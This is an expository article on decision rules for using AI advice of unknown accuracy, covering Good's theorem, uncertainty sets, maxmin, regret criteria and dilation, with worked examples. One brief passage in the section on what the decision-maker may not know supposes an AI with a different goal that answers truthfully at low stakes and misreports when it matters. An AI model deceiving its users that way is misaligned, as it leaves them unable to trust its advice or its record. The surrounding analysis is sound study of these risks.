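# Decision rules that guarantee gains from AI advice of unknown accuracy

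## Deciding with advice of unknown accuracy

A decision rule for advice is a plan, fixed before the advice arrives, that assigns an action to every combination of what a person already knows and the advice she might receive. Statisticians and economists have developed the theory of such rules since the middle of the twentieth century, largely for decision-makers who know how reliable their advisor is. People who use AI systems often don't know how reliable the advice is. A research funder can get a language model's forecast for every proposal and still have no good way to tell how often such forecasts come true. Under some conditions, she can still find a rule that is sure to do at least as well, on average, as ignoring the forecasts. Most of the theory concerns those conditions and the consequences of being wrong about them.

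### The decision problem

The decision-maker does not yet know some fact about the world, called the state θ, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how large an effect an experiment will find. She has her own information x, which includes how sure she feels, and an AI advisor sends her a prediction or recommendation y. She then takes an action d and receives a payoff u(d, θ). A rule is a function d(x, y) that turns both signals into an action. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses the same setup, but with a loss to minimise instead of a payoff.

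Calculating a rule's expected payoff requires the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of the truth, the decision maker's own signal and the advice. The expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs in each combination, weighted by their probabilities. A decision maker who picks the rule with the highest expected payoff maximises expected utility. The baseline is the best rule that ignores the advice. To find it, she needs only the relation between her own signal and the truth, which she may know well from her track record.

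In a simple example, a decision-maker answers yes-or-no questions and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yes and no are correct equally often, and neither her accuracy nor the AI's depends on which is correct. She is confident in half the cases and right in 90% of them, and unsure in the other half and right in 55% of them. Her baseline is therefore 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725. The AI is right with probability q in both kinds of case, and its errors are independent of hers.

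Suppose for the moment that q is 0.8 and that she knows it. Over 1,000 cases the joint distribution then looks like this:

| | Both right | Only she is right | Only the AI is right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (500 cases) | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Unsure (500 cases) | 220 | 55 | 180 | 45 |

The two middle columns show the disagreements. When she is confident and the AI disagrees, she is right 90 times and the AI 40, so she should keep her answer. When she is unsure and they disagree, she is right 55 times and the AI 180, so she should switch to its answer. With this rule she gets 360 + 90 + 220 + 180 = 850 cases right, compared with 725 for the baseline.

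The same arithmetic works for any q she knows. If q is above 0.55, she should defer when she is unsure, and if it is above 0.9, she should defer in every case. Between 0.45 and 0.55, the advice is worth nothing to her. Below 0.45, it is useful again because she can do the opposite of what it recommends when she is unsure. An AI she knows to be right 20% of the time is therefore worth exactly as much to her as one she knows to be right 80% of the time.

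### Free advice when the joint distribution is known

If she knows q, hearing the advice never leaves her worse off in the example, whatever the value of q. This holds generally because she can always ignore the advice. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, made this precise. He counted one "experiment", or source of data about an unknown state, as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, every level of risk attainable with the second was also attainable with the first. By this definition, her own signal together with the AI's advice is more informative than her own signal alone. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, gives the equivalent modern formulation, in which the less informative signal is a garbling of the other. This means someone could produce it from the other by discarding parts or adding noise, with no further knowledge of the state.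 Her own signal is a garbling of the pair because she can produce it by discarding the advice.

Blackwell's comparison requires knowing how likely each signal is in each state, which is usually unknown for an AI advisor. It can be made without assigning probabilities to the states themselves.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in a three-page note of 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds forerunners in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a chapter of Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Hold her own signal fixed. Without the advice she must choose one action for all the messages she might have received, and her expected payoff is

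max over d of [ Σ over y of Σ over θ of P(θ, y) u(d, θ) ].

With the advice she may choose a separate action for each message, which gives

Σ over y of max over d of [ Σ over θ of P(θ, y) u(d, θ) ].

The second quantity cannot be smaller, since any single action that she could have taken throughout is still open to her message by message.

The unsure row of the table illustrates the inequality. Without advice, she can keep her answer, which gets 275 of the 500 cases right, or reverse it, which gets 225. With advice, she can keep her answer when the advice agrees, which gets 220 right, and reverse it when the advice disagrees, which gets 180 right, for a total of 400. In the confident row, keeping her answer is best whether or not the advice agrees, so the total stays at 450. Torsell states that, in general, the gain is strict unless the same actions are best whatever the observation is.

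Byun and Wilder prove a counterpart for numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors, scored by squared error. The residual AI signal is the part of the AI's forecast that the decision maker could not have predicted from her own. If the joint distribution is fixed and known, and the residual is correlated with the truth, some rule that uses the residual has a strictly lower expected loss than the baseline. This holds even if the correlation is negative, in which case she subtracts the residual instead of adding it.

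Good's theorem depends on premises that matter a good deal for AI advice, which Ahmed and Salow set out in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must be free, it must not affect the events on which the payoff depends, and the agent must maximise expected utility and update her beliefs by conditional probability. In their example of a racing tip, the listener need not think the tipster reliable, but she must have a probability that the horse wins if he forecasts a win and another if he forecasts a loss. The theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation, calculated from those probabilities, and a tip can still mislead her. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem no longer holds in general if her beliefs are too imprecise to yield single probabilities. Ahmed and Salow also dispute it for observations so blurred that the observer cannot tell exactly what she has learnt, such as a glance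 at an unmarked clock face. A written recommendation seems less open to this objection than to the others.

The premise that advice is free fails fairly often in practice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement, and that experts in high-stakes work lose significant time reconciling the two. In the table, she and the AI disagree in 365 of 1,000 cases, and the advice yields 125 extra correct answers. If resolving each disagreement takes time worth more than about a third of the value of a correct answer, she would do better without the advice. Asking only when she is unsure reduces the disagreements to 235 and keeps all 125 extra correct answers.

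### How human-AI teams perform

A person who sees an AI's answer can ignore it or copy it, so on the known-distribution benchmark she should do at least as well as either she or the AI would alone. In experiments, people fall short of this.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects by Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. Humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but underperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). This second gap was 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options.

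The combination outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. One set of experiments in the sample, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying bird images, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. The pattern is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

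These experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems and draws on almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but they did worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). On this evidence, more capable systems have not closed that second gap.

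The second estimate deserves less confidence than the first, because only 171 effects from 54 experiments included the AI working alone, and removing outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to 0.20. In the comparison with humans alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign of selective publication. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

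For someone deciding whether to use advice at all, the comparison with humans alone is the relevant one, because it is closest to the baseline. The gain is clearly positive on average but varies enormously between experiments, so an average over hundreds of tasks gives her little assurance about her own. The shortfall against the better of the human and the AI alone shows that participants did not use the best rule for the joint distribution they faced, but it does not show why. People may rely on the AI too much or too little through ordinary errors of judgement. Byun and Wilder add that people do not know how good the AI is on their particular task, which could explain the shortfall even if they were perfectly rational.

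### What the decision-maker may not know

The accuracy of AI advice can be hard to determine. Byun and Wilder observe that developers keep changing their models, people keep finding new uses for them, and some uses, especially scientific discovery, inherently go beyond what the system has been tested on. A scientist can easily collect a model's forecasts for a long list of possible experiments, but she has to run the experiments to find out which forecasts were right, and that is expensive.

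She may not know the AI's accuracy (q in the example) or how much its errors overlap with her own. If an AI is right 75% of the time, both when she is confident and when she is unsure, deferring to it when unsure gives her an accuracy of 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825. But an AI that is always right when she is confident and right half the time when she is unsure also has an overall accuracy of 75%. Deferring to that one when unsure gives her 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which is below her baseline of 0.725. She can't tell the two systems apart from their overall accuracy, the figure a developer is most likely to publish.

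If she is certain that the AI's errors are independent of hers, she can work out q from how often they agree, without checking any answers. In her confident cases they agree with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so an agreement rate of 74% implies that q is 0.8. If the errors might overlap, the same rate is compatible with any accuracy in those cases from 64%, if the AI repeats all her mistakes, to 84%, if it repeats none. The two-confidence example, which assumes independent errors and an unknown q, therefore best fits someone who has just started using a new model and has no run of its answers to compare with her own.

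Accuracy and overlap describe how well the advisor's information tracks the state, but an advisor with good information can still report it untruthfully. An AI whose training gave it a goal other than hers might answer correctly when the stakes are low and misreport when a wrong action would serve that goal. Its past record would then be a poor guide to the next case. The problem is that she doesn't know the pattern of misreporting. If she did, Good's theorem would still apply, and she could even gain by reversing the advice.

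### A set of distributions in place of one

Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty", and climate scientists call it "deep uncertainty" (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). Manski separates two sources of it, sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and identification problems, which remain however much data of the same kind one collects. His standard example of an identification problem is missing outcomes.

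Manski's method for missing outcomes also applies to an AI's track record. Suppose the only evidence about q is a log of the AI's past answers, with no human answers for comparison. Someone later verified 60% of the entries and found 80% of those correct. If every unverified answer was wrong, the AI's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and if every one was right, it is 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88. A log ten times as long with the same share unverified would leave the range just as wide. Assuming that the verified answers were typical would give a single figure, 0.80, but people may well have verified the easy ones. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions.

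The decision-maker can instead keep the whole range. An uncertainty set, also called an ambiguity set or a credal set, contains all the joint distributions she treats as possible. In the two-confidence example, where everything but q is settled, her set has one distribution for each q from 0.48 to 0.88, the range she gets from the log. Byun and Wilder's set is similarly narrow. They fix how her signal relates to the truth and to the AI's signal, and leave open only the covariance between the AI's signal and the truth. Doubts about overlap or truthfulness add more distributions to a set.

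A Bayesian would object that she should put a probability on each value of q. Byun and Wilder agree that she can. Averaging over a prior on the AI's quality leaves a single joint distribution, so the benchmark applies again, including Good's theorem. In the example, the payoff from deferring when unsure is 0.45 + 0.5q, so only the mean of q matters. If she thinks all values between 0.48 and 0.88 are equally likely, the mean is 0.68 and deferring is worth 0.79 to her, which is above 0.725.

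The difficulty is choosing the prior. A colleague with the same log, who suspects that the unverified answers were mostly wrong, might settle on a mean of 0.52. For her, deferring is worth 0.71, so she should ignore the AI. Neither person can tell from the log who is right, and each is assured of doing well only by her own probabilities. If they don't choose a prior, they can agree on less, but what they agree on does not depend on a guess. Deferring when unsure has an expected payoff between 0.69 and 0.89, and ignoring the AI has an expected payoff of 0.725 whatever the value of q.

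## What counts as a guaranteed gain

Given the log described above, a decision-maker who defers to the AI when she is unsure could end up better or worse off than if she ignored it. Whether she should defer depends on what she wants guaranteed. Researchers use at least four standards, which can lead to different rules for the same uncertainty set.

### Four standards

Write V(d, P) for the expected payoff of rule d under the joint distribution P, and d₀ for the baseline.

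| Standard | Definition | What she compares |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed gain | V(d, P) ≥ V(d₀, P) for every P in the set, with > for at least one | The rule and the baseline, under each distribution in turn |
| Higher worst case | min over P of V(d, P) > min over P of V(d₀, P) | The rule at its worst and the baseline at its worst, possibly under different distributions |
| Largest worst-case improvement | max over d of min over P of [V(d, P) − V(d₀, P)] | The rule and the baseline under the same distribution, whichever is least favourable to the rule |
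| Smallest worst-case regret | min over d of max over P of [max over d′ of V(d′, P) − V(d, P)] | The rule and the best possible rule for each distribution |

Byun and Wilder use this definition of a guaranteed gain, with losses in place of payoffs. Decision theorists call the same relation weak dominance. Manski reports a consensus among them that decisions should respect dominance, so if some rule offers a guaranteed gain, the decision maker has no good reason to keep ignoring the AI. Often no rule offers one, and she must choose among undominated actions, which Manski calls the fundamentally hard part of deciding under uncertainty.

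The other standards still select a rule in that case. Maxmin expected utility selects the rule with the highest worst-case expected utility, and minimax regret selects the one with the smallest worst-case regret. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) traces the study of maxmin to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to a 1951 proposal by Savage.

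### A guaranteed gain in the two-confidence example

If people had verified 75% of the log instead of 60%, and had again found 80% of those answers correct, the same calculation would put the AI's accuracy q between 0.60 and 0.85. By deferring when unsure, she would be right with probability 0.45 + 0.5q, which is between 75% and 87.5%. This is a guaranteed gain because even 75% exceeds the baseline of 72.5%.

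She doesn't need to know q to use this rule. Its advantage over the baseline is 0.5 × (q − 0.55), which is positive whenever q is above 0.55. If 80% of the verified answers are correct, she can be sure that q is above 0.55 once people have verified about 69% of the log (0.55 / 0.8). Following the AI in every case doesn't guarantee a gain, even when q is above 0.55. She could be right 85% of the time, but at q = 0.60 she would be 12.5 points below the baseline.

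The guarantee doesn't depend on independent errors either, because she takes the AI's answer when she is unsure and her own otherwise. It does depend on the AI being right at least 55% of the time when she is unsure. She has to assume this, because the log gives only the AI's overall accuracy.

With independent errors, deferring when unsure is the best rule for every q between 0.55 and 0.90, so it meets all four standards in this example and her regret is zero throughout the range. When the best rule changes from one distribution to another, a rule can meet some of the standards and fail others.

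All four concern expected payoffs, which are averages over many cases, so none guarantees that any single decision will improve. At q = 0.8, deferring when unsure corrects an average of 180 of her errors in every 1,000 cases, but it also replaces 55 of her right answers with wrong ones. Any rule that sometimes overrules her will replace some right answers with wrong ones, unless the AI is always right in the cases where she is overruled.

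A short run of decisions can also turn out badly. If q is 0.60, the bottom of the range, and she defers in ten unsure cases, she has about a 32% chance of getting fewer right answers than if she had kept her own. The expected gain at that accuracy is only 5 percentage points per unsure case, which is too small to show reliably in ten cases.

### When a higher worst case is enough

The baseline's payoff is the same for every q and throughout Byun and Wilder's uncertainty set, so a rule with a higher worst-case payoff than the baseline also guarantees a gain over it.

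Suppose the baseline's payoff is v₀ under every distribution in the set, and the lowest payoff of some rule d across the set is above v₀. For every distribution P in the set, V(d, P) is at least that lowest payoff, so it is also above v₀. Rule d therefore beats the baseline under every distribution in the set, which is more than a guaranteed gain requires.

A constant baseline also means that the maxmin rule is the one with the largest worst-case improvement, since subtracting v₀ from every payoff doesn't change which rule has the highest minimum. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) proves a version of this for sequences of decisions in which each action affects the situation the decision-maker faces next.

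Conversely, a rule that offers a guaranteed gain has a worst case at least as high as the baseline's, though not always higher. It can't be lower because the baseline does no better than the rule under the distribution where the rule does worst. If she knew only that q was between 0.55 and 0.85, deferring when unsure would still offer a guaranteed gain, but its worst case would be 0.725, the same as the baseline's, so comparing only the worst cases would give no reason to prefer it.

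### When her own accuracy is uncertain too

People are often also unsure of their own accuracy, such as when they start working on an unfamiliar kind of case. Suppose the decision-maker considers two scenarios possible. In scenario A, the cases resemble her past ones, and she is right 90% of the time and the AI 70%. In scenario B, the cases are new to both her and the AI, and she is right 60% of the time and the AI 65%. She cannot tell which scenario she is in, and she no longer has a feeling of confidence that separates easy cases from hard ones. Without the AI, she would keep her own answer in both scenarios, so that is her baseline.

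| Rule | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Worst payoff | Worst difference from baseline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her own answer | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Follow the AI | 70 | 65 | 65 | −20 | 20 |
| Follow the AI in a random fifth of cases | 86 | 61 | 61 | −4 | 4 |

Under maxmin she follows the AI, because its worst payoff is 65 and hers is 60. If scenario A is true, she then loses 20 points against the baseline. The proof fails here because it assumes the baseline earns the same amount in every scenario. Both rules do worst in B, so maxmin compares them only there, and her large advantage in A doesn't count. If she maximised expected utility, she would follow the AI only if she gave B a probability above 80%.

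She might still have a reason to choose maxmin, for example if she must get at least 65% right. Maxmin guarantees her a minimum payoff, but not that she will do at least as well as she would have alone.

A similar gap appears in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2026), where someone makes a maxmin decision, sees some data, narrows the uncertainty set and decides again. Cheng calls the change an objective improvement if it raises the expected payoff under the true distribution, whichever member of the set that is. If the narrower set still contains the true distribution, the new decision earns at least the old one's worst-case payoff, but the old decision may have been earning more than that. Cheng proves that no way of using the data can guarantee objective improvement in every decision problem unless the data identify the true distribution.

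### Measuring from the baseline

She would have seen the loss in scenario A if she had subtracted the baseline's payoff before looking for the worst case. Following the AI changes her payoff by −20 in A and by +5 in B, so its worst-case improvement is −20. Keeping her own answer, the baseline, always gives an improvement of zero, so it has the better worst case.

Since the baseline always scores zero, the highest worst-case improvement can never be negative. A rule that attains it does at least as well as the baseline under every distribution in the set. If the highest score is positive, the rule beats the baseline under all of them. If it is zero, she loses nothing by this measure by keeping the baseline, but another rule may match the baseline under one distribution and beat it under others, as deferring did when q could be as low as 0.55.

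Petrik and colleagues developed this standard, which they call robust baseline regret, for organisations that want to replace a strategy already in use. The organisation has a simulator built from past data and known limits on how wrong it can be. The task is to find the largest number ζ (zeta) such that some new strategy earns at least ζ more than the current one in every version of the world those limits allow. Each comparison evaluates both strategies in the same version of the world.

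The usual safety test is cruder, accepting a new strategy only if its lowest possible return is at least as high as the current strategy's highest. Petrik and colleagues criticize this test with an example in which both strategies pass through the same uncertain stage, worth either +10 or −10, and the new one gains an extra 1 elsewhere. The new strategy therefore returns 11 or −9, and the current one returns 10 or −10. The test rejects the new strategy because −9 is less than 10, even though it returns 1 more than the current strategy in either case. It would also reject the current strategy compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

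This advantage over the usual test exists only when the same unknown fact affects both payoffs. Suppose the decision-maker's accuracy could be anything from 60% to 90% and the AI's anything from 65% to 70%, in any combination. The worst difference from following the AI is then 65 − 90 = −25 percentage points, which is what the usual test computes. The comparison improves on that test only if she knows something about how the two accuracies are related, such as that cases that are hard for her are also hard for the AI.

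The rule with the largest worst-case improvement may also have to choose at random. In another of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the current strategy earns 2 in one version of the world and 1 in the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 in both. Each is a guaranteed gain because it does better than the current strategy in one version and equally well in the other. Choosing between them by coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than the current strategy in both versions. Maxmin selects the alternative that always earns 2, so the two standards can disagree even when both lead to a guaranteed gain.

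Petrik and colleagues show that finding the exact solution for long sequences of decisions is NP-hard, which makes it computationally intractable in general. The problem becomes tractable when the results of the current strategy are known exactly. As a practical shortcut, they assume these results are known, because the data usually come from running that strategy. In their simulations, this shortcut improved on the current strategy even when the simulator was poor, whereas trusting the simulator could do significantly worse than making no change.

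### A baseline taken from medical practice

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) applies the same comparison to treatment policies that an algorithm learns from medical records. Doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons that the records don't contain, a problem called hidden confounding. If healthier patients were more likely to receive a drug, the drug will look better than it is, and adding more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

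Kallus and Zhou's uncertainty set has one main parameter, Γ (gamma). For each patient, the true odds of having received a treatment may differ from the odds estimated from the records by at most a factor of Γ. A value of 1 means the records contain everything relevant. They then look for the policy that minimizes the largest possible shortfall against a fixed baseline, usually the current standard of care.

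When policies are compared over a set of possible joint distributions, the choice of baseline can change which policy comes out best. If the joint distribution were known, changing the baseline would add the same amount to every policy's score and leave their order unchanged. The choice also matters for a user of AI advice who is unsure of her own accuracy, because the best rule that ignores the advice may differ between distributions. She has to choose one fixed rule that she doesn't want to fall below.

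Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough to cover the actual confounding. Outcomes must also be bounded, every kind of patient must have had a real chance of each treatment, and the algorithm must search a limited class of policies that includes the baseline. If the computed worst-case improvement exceeds the sampling error, the policy is guaranteed to beat the baseline, and anyone can check this before using the policy.

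Kallus and Zhou tried the method on the Women's Health Initiative, a research programme on hormone replacement therapy that ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, the therapy seemed to cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among the treated women that the researchers had to stop that arm early. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial treatment benefit, whose size they varied.

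When the benefit was moderate, methods that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. The robust method avoided this harm and, for moderate values of Γ, improved on the baseline. When the benefit was large enough for treatment to help almost everyone, the robust method did worse than a method that ignored confounding, because it withheld treatment. Since the exercise combined real confounding with an artificial benefit, it is better evidence that the method can prevent harm than of how much improvement to expect in practice.

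### Measuring from the best possible rule

"Regret" has two meanings in this literature. Petrik and colleagues and Kallus and Zhou use it for the gap between a policy and the baseline, and Kallus and Zhou describe their method as minimax regret. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) follows the same usage, in which negative regret means that the new policy improves on the baseline. Savage and Manski use "regret" for the shortfall from the best rule for the true distribution, which can never be negative.

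Under any given distribution, a rule's advantage over the baseline equals the baseline's regret minus the rule's regret. A rule therefore guarantees a gain only if its regret is no higher than the baseline's under every distribution. The minimax regret criterion limits only a rule's largest regret across distributions, so a rule can meet it and still perform worse than the baseline under some distributions.

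This happens in the two scenarios. Following the AI in a random fifth of cases lowers the largest regret to 4 points, the lowest possible with these options, but loses 4 points against the baseline in scenario A. If she rules out random choices, she keeps her own answer under minimax regret but still follows the AI under maxmin. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse these two criteria, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

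*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which also studies treatment policies under hidden confounding, compares the standards directly. When the data don't show whether a treatment helps or harms a group, the policy with the largest worst-case improvement keeps whatever the baseline does for that group. The minimax-regret policy instead treats a random share of the group, and the share is larger the more the possible benefit exceeds the possible harm.

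The same contrast applies to the original log, where q is between 0.48 and 0.88. Deferring changes her accuracy in unsure cases by between −7 and +33 points. She keeps her own answer under worst-case improvement, and also under maxmin because her baseline is constant here. Under minimax regret, she defers in a random 82.5% of her unsure cases. Over all her cases, this could lower her accuracy by up to 2.9 points from the baseline or raise it by up to 13.6.

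## Maximising the worst case, and when that means ignoring the advice

With the original log, a decision-maker who applies maxmin keeps all her own answers, even though the AI may be right up to 88% of the time. If her uncertainty set includes even one advisor whose advice is worthless to her, ignoring the advice is optimal under maxmin, however good the other advisors in the set are.

### The rule and its axioms

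The maxmin rule is the rule d that attains

max over d of [ min over P of V(d, P) ],

where P ranges over the uncertainty set. The rules she compares may involve chance, such as deferring in a random half of her unsure cases. Statisticians usually write the criterion in terms of losses and call it minimax.

Wald made the criterion central to statistics in his 1950 book on decision functions. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences. They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

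Several of the axioms also hold for someone who maximises expected utility. She must rank all her options consistently, and she must not choose an option when another would be better in every state. But expected utility also requires that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option pays the same in every state. They also require uncertainty aversion, which means that if she finds two options equally good, she must like a coin toss between them at least as much as either.

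Someone who knows nothing about an AI's accuracy might equally dislike betting that its next answer is right and betting that it is wrong. It makes sense for her to prefer tossing a coin to choose between the two bets, because that wins half the time whatever the accuracy.

### When a worthless advisor is possible

Suppose people have again checked 60% of the answers in the AI's log, but found only 75% of them correct, so the AI's accuracy q is between 0.45 and 0.85. Everything else in the two-confidence example stays the same, including the independent errors and the baseline of 72.5%.

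| Rule | Right if q = 0.45 | Right if q = 0.50 | Right if q = 0.85 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her own answer | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Defer in a random half of unsure cases | 70% | 71.25% | 80% | 70% |
| Defer whenever unsure | 67.5% | 70% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Always follow the AI | 45% | 50% | 85% | 45% |

Under maxmin she keeps her own answer. No other rule has a better worst case, because at q = 0.50 the advice doesn't help her and no rule gets more than 72.5% right.

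The same reasoning applies to any decision in which her own signal has a known relation to the truth. The baseline then earns the same payoff, v₀, under every distribution in the set, so its worst case is v₀. If the advice is worthless under one of those distributions, no rule earns more than v₀ there, so no rule has a higher worst case than the baseline.

Under maxmin, only the lower limit of the range for q matters. She would still ignore the AI if q could be as high as 1 instead of 0.85, but if she could raise the lower limit from 0.45 to 0.56, she would defer whenever unsure, because her worst case would then be 73%. Someone who intends to use maxmin can therefore gain a lot from evidence that the AI is never very bad, but nothing from evidence that it is sometimes excellent.

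A hostile advisor has the same effect as a worthless one only if a helpful advisor is also possible. Suppose she knows that q is either 0.2 or 0.8. If she defers to the AI when unsure, she gets 85% right if q is 0.8 and 55% if it is 0.2. If she reverses its answers when unsure, she gets 55% right if q is 0.8 and 85% if it is 0.2. For any fixed rule, the average of the payoffs at 0.2 and 0.8 equals the payoff at 0.5, which is at most the baseline of 72.5%, so at least one of the two payoffs is no higher than the baseline. If she could rule out 0.8, she would reverse the AI's answers when unsure.

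In the extreme case, she knows nothing about how the message relates to the truth. *When Ignorance is Bliss* gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set contains every joint distribution consistent with the known odds of the two diseases, the treatment that is best on those odds alone is also the maxmin choice. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) extends the result to cases where the odds of the state may lie anywhere in a range. Ignoring the message is then optimal if, for each value in the range, the set includes a distribution with those odds under which the message is worthless.

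Maxmin can therefore be useless for deciding how to act on evidence. In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) report that maxmin gives trivial recommendations when a planner uses data to choose between a new treatment and the status quo. They use regret instead.

### Deciding before the message and after it

The table compares complete rules, which she chooses before seeing the AI's message. She could instead wait for the message, use it to update every distribution in her set, and then pick the action with the best worst case. The two procedures can lead to different actions, but never when the set contains only one distribution.

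Suppose a decision-maker can take a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes. Yes and no are equally likely, and she has no information of her own. An AI will tell her yes or no. It is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and she knows only that its accuracy q lies between 0.2 and 0.9.

Before the AI answers, the bet has an expected profit of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 whatever q is, so she accepts it. If the AI says yes, the probability of yes becomes q, which is between 0.2 and 0.9, and at worst she expects to lose 0.2. If it says no, the probability of yes becomes 1 − q, which is between 0.1 and 0.8, and at worst she expects to lose 0.3. If she applies maxmin after hearing the answer, she refuses the bet in both cases and earns nothing. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the AI.

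Among complete rules, accepting the bet whatever the AI says has the best worst case:

| Rule | Expected profit if q = 0.2 | Expected profit if q = 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever the AI says | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accept only after a yes | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Accept only after a no | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement arises because she imagines a different AI after each message. After a yes, the worst case is an AI that is right 20% of the time, and after a no, it is one that is right 90% of the time, but the same AI can't be both. If q is 0.2, accepting after a yes loses 0.2 on average and accepting after a no gains 0.4, for an average gain of 0.1. A person who waits for the message before deciding doesn't take this offset into account.

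Statisticians call what happens to her probabilities dilation. She begins with exactly 1/2, and every possible message replaces it with a wide range containing 1/2. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The second toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. Once someone sees the first toss, whichever way it lands, the probability of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1.

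### How free advice can hurt

Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with Good's result that free information is worth having. The argument that a maxmin agent should pay to avoid free advice needs the following premises:

1. Her uncertainty is a set of distributions, and every message she might receive dilates the probability that matters to her decision.
2. When she hears a message, she updates each distribution in the set by ordinary conditional probability.
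3. She then takes the action with the best worst case over the updated set.
4. She knows in advance that she will do this, and she cannot bind herself to do anything else.
5. She values the chance to hear the message by the worst case of what she will in fact go on to do.

Under these premises, listening is worth 0 in the betting example and not listening is worth 0.1. Grünwald and Halpern credit Seidenfeld with observing that such an agent would accept a small loss to stay uninformed, and they report that he considers this a flaw in applying maxmin after the message.

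Their example shows how large the loss can be. A person must predict whether an event with probability 2/3 will happen, after seeing a signal whose relation to the event is completely unknown. She can be right two thirds of the time by ignoring the signal and predicting that the event will happen. If she instead conditions on the signal and then applies maxmin, every probability from 0 to 1 is possible, so she tosses a coin and is right half the time.

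Dilation requires a set that includes, or lies on both sides of, a distribution under which the message and the event are independent. In the betting example, this is the AI with q = 0.5. If an advisor might be worthless, a complete maxmin rule may therefore gain nothing from the advice, and someone who waits to hear the advice before deciding may be harmed by it. If the AI's accuracy were certain to be above 0.5, a yes would always raise the probability of yes and a no would always lower it, so neither message would cause dilation.

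Such sets are easy to find. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that anyone who has only a range for an event's probability, and can toss independent coins, can construct another event that a coin toss will dilate. The betting example has this structure. The AI's message behaves like a fair coin, "the AI is right" is the event with an uncertain probability, and the two together determine whether the answer is yes.

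Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects events that people care about. They advised statisticians who work with sets of probabilities not to worry about dilation, but not to dismiss it either. They knew of real cases, including one in which Weichselberger and Pöhlmann found dilation in an expert system, an early kind of AI program, and suggested not collecting the information that caused it.

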